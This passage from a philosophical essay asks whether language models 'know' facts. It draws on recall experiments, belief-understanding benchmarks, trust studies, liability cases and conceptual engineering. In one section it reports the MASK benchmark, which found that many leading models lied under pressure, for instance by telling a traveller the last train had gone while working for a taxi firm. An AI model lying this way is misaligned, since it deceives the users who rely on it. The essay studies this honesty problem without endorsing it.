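- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four of a set of ordinary questions. Two ask for the fact in the order of the article and two in reverse, each in a different wording.

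This is a much stricter definition of knowing than the one Petroni and colleagues used, and it covers both rewording and reversal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they failed at least one of the four questions for 25–33% of the facts. So they directly knew roughly two thirds.

Models did better when they could first write out intermediate reasoning, or "thinking". Across the study, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. The reversal curse had therefore weakened by 2026 but hadn't gone away. Models still did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but when they could choose from four answers, they recognised the right one equally often in either direction.

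Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, as Gekhman and colleagues did with the knowledge they found inside smaller models. The comparison works better here because the newer models do eventually produce many of the answers. In one example, a model might answer directly that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. With time to think, it could run through bands from Manchester and recall where each one started, as many people would. We'd normally say that a person who found the answer this way had known it all along.

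The claim that models encode nearly everything is open to some doubt. The prompts that test for encoding contain, on average, about a hundred words of the original article, and a passage that long narrows down what could come next. The researchers tried to remove facts a reader could guess, but they used another language model to do it. A model may also work out an answer it never stored, which is why the researchers didn't allow thinking when they tested for encoding.

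### Understanding the word "know"

A model could hold facts firmly and still misunderstand what it is to know one. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested models' understanding of knowledge in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They took 500 true sentences, such as "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994", and made a false version of each, in this case by changing Japan to the UK. They used the sentences to write 13,000 questions of 13 kinds, a set called KaBLE, and put them to 15 models. The table shows how often some of the models were right. In the questions, *p* stands for one of the sentences.

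| Question | Sentence *p* | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that *p*? | False | 91.4% | 83.0% | 96.8% | 74.5% |
| James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*? | False | 87.4% | 74.0% | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*? | False | 64.4% | 22.0% | 69.0% | 54.4% |
| James knows that Mary knows that *p*. Is it true that *p*? | True | 95.0% | 88.4% | 35.8% | 78.4% |

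The models were much worse at acknowledging a false belief when the user held it than when James did. In one case, the user said they believed that China lends dragons to foreign zoos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the user didn't believe this, because dragons don't exist, but it accepted that James believed it. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that training taught the models to correct false statements even when nobody asked whether they were true. The question is also strange, since people rarely state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. GPT-4o sometimes replied that only the user could say.

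The last row shows whether models treat "know" as factive, meaning that if Mary knows that *p*, then *p* is true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed that *p* was true only about a third of the time, although when asked another question it said 99.4% of the time that Mary knew it. Taken alone, the first response could be defended, since people often say that someone knows something when it isn't true. But a careful listener who wasn't sure that *p* was true wouldn't have agreed that Mary knew it.

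This would be a serious fault in an assistant that took notes for a doctor or a court, but it isn't evidence that the assistant knows nothing. A small child can know where the biscuits are before she understands the word "know", and a honeybee can know things without ever understanding it. In the dragon example, the model went wrong by applying a fact about dragons to a question about the user. A perfect score wouldn't show that a model knew other things either, since it could learn as a rule about words that "*p*" follows from "Mary knows that *p*". KaBLE tests whether models have the concept of knowledge, which matters mainly to someone who thinks that knowing a fact requires thinking of oneself as knowing it, as Sosa's reflective knowledge perhaps does.

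### Right about capitals, wrong about clubs

Error rates on factual questions depend so much on the questions that it is hard to give a single figure. GPT-4o misjudged about 4% of the true sentences in KaBLE and 9% of the false ones when it only had to say whether they were true. On the harder test by Calderon and colleagues, the stronger models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed on about a third of the facts when answering directly. If thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that they encode but can't recall, they would still fail on about a tenth to a fifth of all the facts.

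Errors are more common on rare facts. For the strongest models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few points in encoding, but often more than 25 points in recall. Training text states that Berlin is the capital of Germany in many wordings and in both orders, but it may mention a minor band's first concert only once. When a question about either calls for a name, the network can produce a plausible one in an equally fluent sentence.

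A clerk can also know about trains and nothing about flights. If she made up flight times as confidently as she gave train times, we would stop asking her about flights, but we could still say she knew when the Berlin train left. It seems reasonable to judge what a language model knows the same way, fact by fact. We could then say a model knows the capital of Germany but not where an obscure club was founded.

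A reliabilist who wants to say this has to decide which process produced the answer. It could be "answering questions from the network's weights", which has a mediocre record, or "answering questions about capital cities", which has an excellent one. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for people too, since the clerk's answers about trains and flights come from the same brain. It is easier to say that she knows the train times if she can tell which of her answers she is making up. The experiments on familiar names showed that models have some ability to do this. A model that lacked it would be more like a clerk who sincerely mistook her inventions for memories, and we might hesitate to say that such a clerk knew even the train times.

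### How much unity a knower needs

People also fail to connect what they know. Ben, the driver in Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's example, had read that the bridge was closed and drove towards it anyway. A tourist may know that German shops close on Sundays and that tomorrow is Sunday, and still plan to buy bread in the morning. Berglund and colleagues point out that most people are slower to recite the alphabet backwards, and that psychologists have found the same effect with other memorised lists. However, they know of no case in which people learn something in one order and cannot use it at all in the other. Elazar and colleagues say that people rarely contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, which sounds right, but they did not test this.

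If knowledge required perfect unity, nobody would therefore know anything, which is also the result of the strictest definition in Fierro and colleagues. Some philosophers instead require beliefs to form a system in which some are more central, and harder to give up, than others. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether language models protect central beliefs. When models had to explain a surprising situation, they avoided explanations that required revising core knowledge such as common sense. When they had to revise what they had accepted or argue for something, they didn't distinguish core knowledge from the rest.

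We still say that Ben knew about the bridge, probably because a reminder would have been enough. The models in Calderon and colleagues' study often resemble Ben, in that they miss an answer but then pick it from a list or reach it after some reasoning. GPT-3's case with the invented celebrities seems quite different, because none of the many prompts tried made the right name any more likely than a wrong one.

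GPT-3 could say who had composed "Abyssal Melodies" but not what Uriah Hawthorne had composed. It would be odd to say that it knew one but not the other, because for us these are the same fact. When we hear that someone knows who wrote a piece of music, we expect them to be able to answer both questions, and much of the point of the word "know" is that it creates such expectations. So a fair requirement might be that a knower can draw the consequences that are obvious to us, allowing for lapses and a moment's thought. By this standard, GPT-3 didn't know who had composed the piece, even though it could name him. The newest models probably know a great many well-known facts and a smaller share of obscure ones.

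People who doubt that models know things because the models' answers are so fragile should say what evidence would change their minds. A good test would be to train a model on a few documents that state invented facts, each in one order only. Researchers could then ask about the facts in new wordings and in reverse, and set tasks that depend on them, such as planning a journey. Such tasks are especially useful because nearly all studies so far have only scored answers. If the model, with no reminders in the prompt, did about as well as a person who had read the same documents, these sceptics would have little reason left to doubt that it knows the facts.

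The opposite result should worry a defender of ordinary knowledge. Suppose models could handle a new wording only if they had trained on something close to it, even for famous facts and with plenty of time to think. Saying that such a model knew the capital of Germany would tell us almost nothing about how it would answer the next question about Germany. Neither result would affect Goddu and colleagues' comparison of models to maps, since even a map that never contradicted itself would not know anything.

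## What is lost and gained by extending the word

Suppose a porter tells a traveller, "Ask the clerk. She knows when the last train to Berlin leaves." The traveller can conclude that the clerk has the right departure time in mind, can be asked for it in ordinary words, and can act on it herself, for example by hurrying to catch the train. The traveller can also conclude that if she withholds it and somebody is stranded, that person can blame her, and that if she deliberately names a different time, she is lying.

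The word "know" let the porter convey all this without spelling it out. But people who hear that a chatbot knows when the train leaves may draw the same conclusions, and some of those conclusions may be wrong.

### Good informants

Craig (1990), in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, asks why people have the concept of knowledge, instead of looking for a definition that would survive every counterexample. He imagines a small community whose members talk face to face, cooperate, and differ in what they can see and do. They often need information that only someone else has, so they need a way to mark the people worth asking. In an example from Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, a villager who wants to find out whether a tiger is coming might look for someone at the top of a tree, because the villager can see who is up there and people up trees are usually right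 about tigers. A good informant is also honest, nearby and easy to understand. Craig treats these as typical features and doesn't require every knower to have all of them.

The villagers also recommend informants to each other. They can't be sure how much will depend on the answer, so it is safest to recommend only people who are very likely to be right, and not by luck. Craig thinks this pressure turns a concept tied to one person's needs into our concept of knowledge. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, discusses the objection that someone who never tells anybody anything can still know a lot, so knowing can't have much to do with informing. Craig can answer that a need may explain why we have a concept even if not every use of the concept serves that need.

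Craig ties knowledge to informants, not to mere sources of information. A traveller who sees the clerk putting on her coat can infer that the ticket office is about to close, but the clerk hasn't told her so and is, for the moment, only a source, like a clock. Craig, as quoted by MacBain, describes an informant as a "co-operating member of our species", who understands why someone is asking. He concludes that a person who gives right answers without believing them is only a potential source. This would apply to Albert, Radford's quiz contestant. Someone who had noticed that Albert's guesses were usually right could get the date of Queen Elizabeth's death from him, but only by treating him as a source. If language models have no beliefs, they too are only sources, however accurate they are.

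However, Petruzella (2026) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique* that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, and that nobody treats a thermometer this way. He relies partly on readers' own experience and doesn't claim to have done social science. But how people treat a thing doesn't settle what it is, since they also plead with cars that won't start.

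Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that language models may be more like reliable clocks than cooperative speakers. On his view, people pass on knowledge by cooperating, which includes a kind of respect for what the other person is trying to find out. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint activity owes it in return. He argues that we don't owe it to language models, so they can't be showing it to us and aren't cooperating. This argument works only if we are more certain that we owe models no such respect than that they don't take our aims into account. Assistants do seem to take our aims into account in some sense, for example when one warns a traveller that she will miss her train. A clock can't do this, and it is much of what Craig wanted from someone who understands why we are asking.

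### Where the conclusions fail

The table shows what a hearer could conclude if someone said that each of five things "knew" when the last train to Berlin left.

| Conclusion | Timetable | Database | Pre-trained network | Assistant with search | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The time is right | Unless there is a misprint | Unless someone entered it wrongly | Doubtful, since its texts may be old | If its source is right | Yes |
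| One can ask for it | No, one has to look it up | Yes, in a query language | Sometimes, if the wording suits | Yes | Yes |
| It can act on the time | No | Only through other programs | No, it only continues text | Yes, with its tools | Yes |
| One can blame it for hiding the time | No | No | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| It could lie about the time | No | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Yes |

Whether we can conclude from "she knows the time" that the time is right depends partly on how strictly people use "know". If the clerk has the wrong time, we say that she only thought she knew it, but database researchers say that a database "knows" an entry even when it is wrong. They could preserve the conclusion that the entry is right by using the word only for correct entries. Stricter usage wouldn't preserve the other conclusions, because they depend on what the thing can do or its relationship to people.

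People sometimes fail these conditions too. A traveller can't ask a sleeping clerk, a prisoner can't act on most of what he knows, and a toddler gets little blame for not saying where the biscuits are. But these cases have special reasons, which hearers allow for once they learn of them. With the timetable, almost every conclusion that hearers usually draw from "knows" is wrong every time. Saying that it knows when the train leaves tells us only that the time is printed on it, and it would be clearer to say that.

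When people say that an AI assistant knows something, the usual implications of the word fail mainly where they concern blame and lying. If a colleague tells a traveller that the assistant knows about his booking, she means that he won't have to repeat the details and that the assistant will use them when planning his journey. Both are often true. But if the assistant never mentions that his connection is very tight, he shouldn't conclude that it has wronged him.

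### The wrong name for a loop

Saying that machines know things can blur a distinction people need, between information being recorded and a person knowing it. Suppose a sensor records a crack in a rail, nobody looks at the record, and a train derails. "The warning was in the system, but nobody knew" clearly explains what went wrong. If people usually say that the monitoring system knew about the crack, they need a longer sentence to make the same point, and an investigator may waste time finding out whether "knew" means that an engineer had read the warning.

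The computer scientist Drew McDermott saw a similar danger in his own field. His *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticised researchers who named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question until he proves otherwise, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, describes McDermott's similar test for a program that represented happiness as a state of mind by linking two labels. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program works exactly as before but no longer seems to contain anything about happiness.

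Renaming can't expose a language model in this way, because no programmer labelled any part of its weights "Berlin". The warning applies better to what researchers write about models. Dai and colleagues called certain units "knowledge neurons", and later experiments showed that such units also affect grammar. A more literal name, such as "units that change the answer", might have made that result less surprising to readers.

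We can also apply McDermott's test to the verb "know". Suppose we say that an assistant *G0034s* that the last train leaves at 22:14. From what we have observed, we can still expect it to give the time in several languages and to use that time when booking a seat, but we have no grounds yet for blaming it if it stays silent.

### Talk and trust

Talk of machines knowing things seems to be rare in the news. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of news articles with more than 20 billion words for mental verbs used with "AI" and "ChatGPT". The most common verb with "AI" was "needs", which appeared 661 times, often in sentences that imply no more of a mind than "the car needs petrol". With "ChatGPT" it was "knows", which appeared only 32 times. The search presumably missed sentences about "it" or "the chatbot", and people may use such verbs more freely in speech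 than journalists do in print. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng found human-like descriptions becoming more common in the abstracts of computer-science papers.

When people attribute knowledge to a machine, they often seem to mean it literally. In 2021 Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 513 people a story in which a person, a group or an AI-controlled robot knowingly risks causing serious harm. The participants attributed similar mental states to all three. They were generally unwilling to say that the robot only "knew" about the risk, in quotation marks, when given that option. In another experiment, Kneer found that people were as willing to say that a robot had lied as that a human had. But these robots were imaginary, and readers may accept a claim about a character in a story more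 easily than the same claim about the chatbot on their phone. Experts don't agree with one another, as the survey by Fierro and colleagues showed.

If Craig is right about what the word is for, people who think a chatbot knows things should be more willing to take its advice. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming that fits this prediction. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning accepted its advice more often. Those who credited it with more emotions and feelings accepted its advice slightly less often. The study can't show whether these beliefs affected how often people took the advice, since someone who has had good advice from a chatbot may come to think it knows a lot.

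Experiments that vary the wording have found weaker effects. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of products, some in human-like terms and some in technical ones. Overall, the human-like wording didn't make people trust the products more. Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 people use a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system". Using "I" made the chatbot's information seem more accurate in only one of the contexts they tested. Adding a voice had a more general effect. None of these experiments tested the verb "know" by itself.

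Words about knowledge can make people more careful. In an experiment with 404 people answering medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on a system's answers, and got more questions right, when those answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Rejecting such phrases because a machine can't be sure or unsure of anything would mean losing a useful warning.

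People also trust machines too much when nobody has said that they know anything. Freire and colleagues report that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI assistant. When its advice was wrong, they did worse than people without an assistant, yet consulting it made them more confident. The way chatbots write may be part of the reason. DeVilling reports that in October 2024 a chatbot with no access to a clock said it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. A person who gives the time to the minute without hesitating has usually just looked at a clock, so her manner is a good sign that she is right. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new problem for the ways we judge more familiar sources.

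DeVilling adds that accurate internal estimates don't solve this. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers, and exactly 35 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, readers can't tell that they should doubt any of the answers. Getting assistants to express such doubts would probably prevent more mistakes than getting journalists to stop writing "knows".

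### Who has to answer for it

If the assistant knew the train was cancelled and didn't say so, it is natural to blame the assistant. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* objects to sentences that make an AI system the agent, because they obscure what the people who build and use it have done. Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument affected how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

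In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected that suggestion.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only people can be accountable for what a language model writes. To be accountable, a speaker must have a place in a practice where others can challenge what they say and impose consequences. A model can't gain such a place by becoming more capable, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one.

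Even if he is right about accountability, it doesn't follow that an assistant knows nothing. A four-year-old may know that a vase is fragile, yet her parents pay for it if she breaks it. So we can, in principle, say that assistants know things and still hold companies responsible for what the assistants do. The danger is that people who accept that an assistant knew something will also assume that it was to blame, and Kneer and Stuart's participants did blame the robot about as much as the human. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when its action led to harm than when it didn't. Kneer and Stuart suggest that people may sense that blaming a machine for real harm could let the responsible humans escape blame.

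### A price of ten bitcoins

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program designed by its director, Maxime Boonen. Boonen had given the program an extreme fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case it lacked market data. One day in April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side left the exchange without its usual prices, and B2C2's program sold ether to other customers' accounts at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered this the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

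The law may treat a contract as void if one side makes a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knows it. But no human knew about these trades when they happened. The programs involved were deterministic, meaning that they always produce the same output from the same input. For such programs, the majority of the judges looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the program made the contract. They asked whether he had known that anyone accepting his fallback price would have to be mistaken, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that mistake. They found that he hadn't, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

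Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

Both approaches settle the case without saying that the program knew anything. The majority's rule works because Boonen himself chose the figure of 10 bitcoins. Suppose instead that a user had told a language-model assistant to trade for a profit, and that the assistant had received a message revealing the fault before it named its price. The developers would know nothing about the trade, and the user might know only what she had asked for. A court applying the majority's rule could then conclude that nobody had known about the mistake.

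A court could avoid this by saying that the assistant knew and counting its knowledge as the user's, as courts often count an employee's knowledge as the employer's. This is probably the best practical argument for extending the word. But a court could instead adopt Mance's question, which concerns only what a reasonable person could have noticed. The trial judge in the case had left room for the law to develop if computers came to have minds of their own.

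### Lies, errors and bees

Someone who refuses to say that language models know or believe anything needs another way to distinguish a lie from an error. DeVilling follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar must know or believe the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. DeVilling thinks language models are more like bullshitters.

The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, tests for something closer to lying. The researchers ask a model a question neutrally, in several ways, to find out what it believes. They also put it in a situation that gives it a reason to answer differently. For instance, an assistant might answer the neutral questions by saying that the last train leaves at 22:14. If it tells a traveller before then that the last train has gone, while working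 for a taxi firm, MASK counts this as a lie. If it gives the same wrong time in both settings, it has made an error. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models of the time often lied under pressure.

Engineers need this distinction because an assistant that makes errors needs better information, whereas one that lies under pressure needs different training. Despite its name, MASK doesn't depend on knowledge, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, and that belief can be false. If the clerk wrongly believes that the train leaves at 21:50 and says "22:14" to mislead someone, she is lying, even though 22:14 is correct. Ren and colleagues therefore identify lies by comparing the model's statements with its beliefs, and use the truth only to measure accuracy.

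A sceptic can avoid "belief" too, by saying that the model contradicted the answer it gave consistently when nobody pressured it. The point can still be made without the ordinary words, but it takes longer. One advantage of the longer version is that it leaves open whether the model was lying or playing a part. McDermott might have wanted researchers to call the result "G0034" until they had settled that question.

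Some reasons for refusing the word to language models would also deny it to animals. If knowers must be able to lie, take the blame or explain themselves, then honeybees know nothing and dogs know little. Craig's account has a similar difficulty, since a dog that has buried a bone doesn't intend to inform anyone where it is. Kusch and McKenna read Craig as describing a family of related concepts, and one could say that the dog has knowledge in a sense that concerns guiding action rather than informing others. But that sense may also apply to an assistant that uses a departure time to plan a journey.

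Almotahari mentions in a footnote that some animal signals are hard to classify as either an informant's or a clock's, and might be a better analogy for language models. A honeybee that has found clover, for example, returns to the hive and dances, and other bees fly in the direction the dance indicates. She does more than a clock, but she presumably has no idea what the other bees want to find out. A sceptic can still separate the bee from the assistant by appealing to needs, as Goddu and colleagues do. The assistant's lack of needs would then disqualify it, rather than its failure as an informant.

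### Flies that decide

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that many mental words apply literally far beyond human beings. Biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons prefer certain stimuli. Figdor thinks these words mean the same as they do when we apply them to people, though most philosophers take them as metaphors or technical terms.

She relies partly on mathematical models that scientists use for both. When a person has to choose quickly between two options, psychologists often describe the process with the drift-diffusion model:

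dx = v dt + s dW

Here *x* is the evidence so far, *v* is the average rate at which it builds up, and *s* dW is random noise. The person chooses when *x* reaches an upper or a lower limit. When the options are hard to tell apart, *v* is small, so the choice takes longer and is more often wrong. Fruit flies that have to choose between two strengths of a smell also take longer when the strengths are similar, and the same model fits their choices. Figdor argues that we should use such discoveries to work out what deciding is, instead of treating the human case as the standard.

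One objection is that the equation also describes a particle drifting through a liquid, and particles don't decide anything. Figdor can reply that *x* represents evidence in the fly but only a position in the liquid. That is fair, but her argument then depends on how we interpret the equation, which is also what people disagree about with language models. Her argument is also harder to extend to "know" than to "decide", because psychologists have no comparable model of knowing that fits both people and networks. Stalnaker's definition, which Paul uses, covers people and ants, but it didn't come from measuring them.

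A more general objection is that extending words in this way takes away most of their meaning. If neurons have preferences, we learn very little from hearing that something has a preference. How serious this problem is for "know" depends on how far the word is extended. When people say that an assistant knows something, hearers can no longer conclude that they may blame it, but they can still conclude that they can ask it and that it can act on what it knows. If people say that a timetable knows something, hearers can conclude almost none of what they would conclude about a person.

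### Changing the word or leaving it alone

In philosophy, conceptual engineering means deliberately revising a word's meaning so that it serves a purpose better. Kusch and McKenna recall four standards that Rudolf Carnap proposed for judging such a revision: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. No way of talking about language models does well on all four.

Keeping "know" as it is scores best for similarity and simplicity, but hearers may draw every conclusion about the model that they would draw about a clerk. Speakers can cancel some of these conclusions if they remember to add a warning, as in "The assistant knows about your booking, but check that it has used the right date."

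A qualified term, such as Paul's "instrumental knowledge" or Chomsky's "cognize", is more exact and may work well among specialists, who can look up the definition. Other people, such as headline writers with little space, are likely to drop the qualification, just as Kneer and Stuart's participants declined the quotation marks.

Freire and colleagues recommend replacing "knows" in some contexts. Instead of saying that a system knows the answer, one can say that its output contains the answer. This avoids implying a mind, but it describes a single output, and people who ask whether a model knows a fact usually want to find out what it will write next time. "Encodes" works better for a pre-trained network, because researchers can define it by a test. But it can't simply replace "knows". Calderon and colleagues needed both words to report their most interesting result, that models had stored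 many facts they couldn't reliably produce when asked. "Encodes" also doesn't describe an assistant that looks up a train and books a seat.

The remaining option is to accept that "know" has several senses. Kusch and McKenna list purposes that philosophers think the word serves besides marking good informants, including signalling that an inquiry can stop, identifying what can be treated as a reason for acting, giving assurance, and separating people who deserve blame from those who don't. They think the concept may have more than one proper function, like a Swiss Army knife. This helps with assistants because some of these purposes apply to them and others don't. If an assistant has just checked the railway's database, "it knows the time" may be a good reason to stop looking, but it gives no assurance unless the railway takes responsibility for the answer.

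Having several senses for the word also makes misunderstandings easier, since two people can use it differently for a whole conversation without noticing. Speakers can avoid this by stating the conclusions they want listeners to draw. For example, a railway could post a notice reading, "Our assistant has today's timetable and can rebook you. It sometimes makes mistakes. We are responsible for what it tells you." Passengers would probably still say that the assistant knows when the last train leaves, but the notice would keep this from doing much harm.
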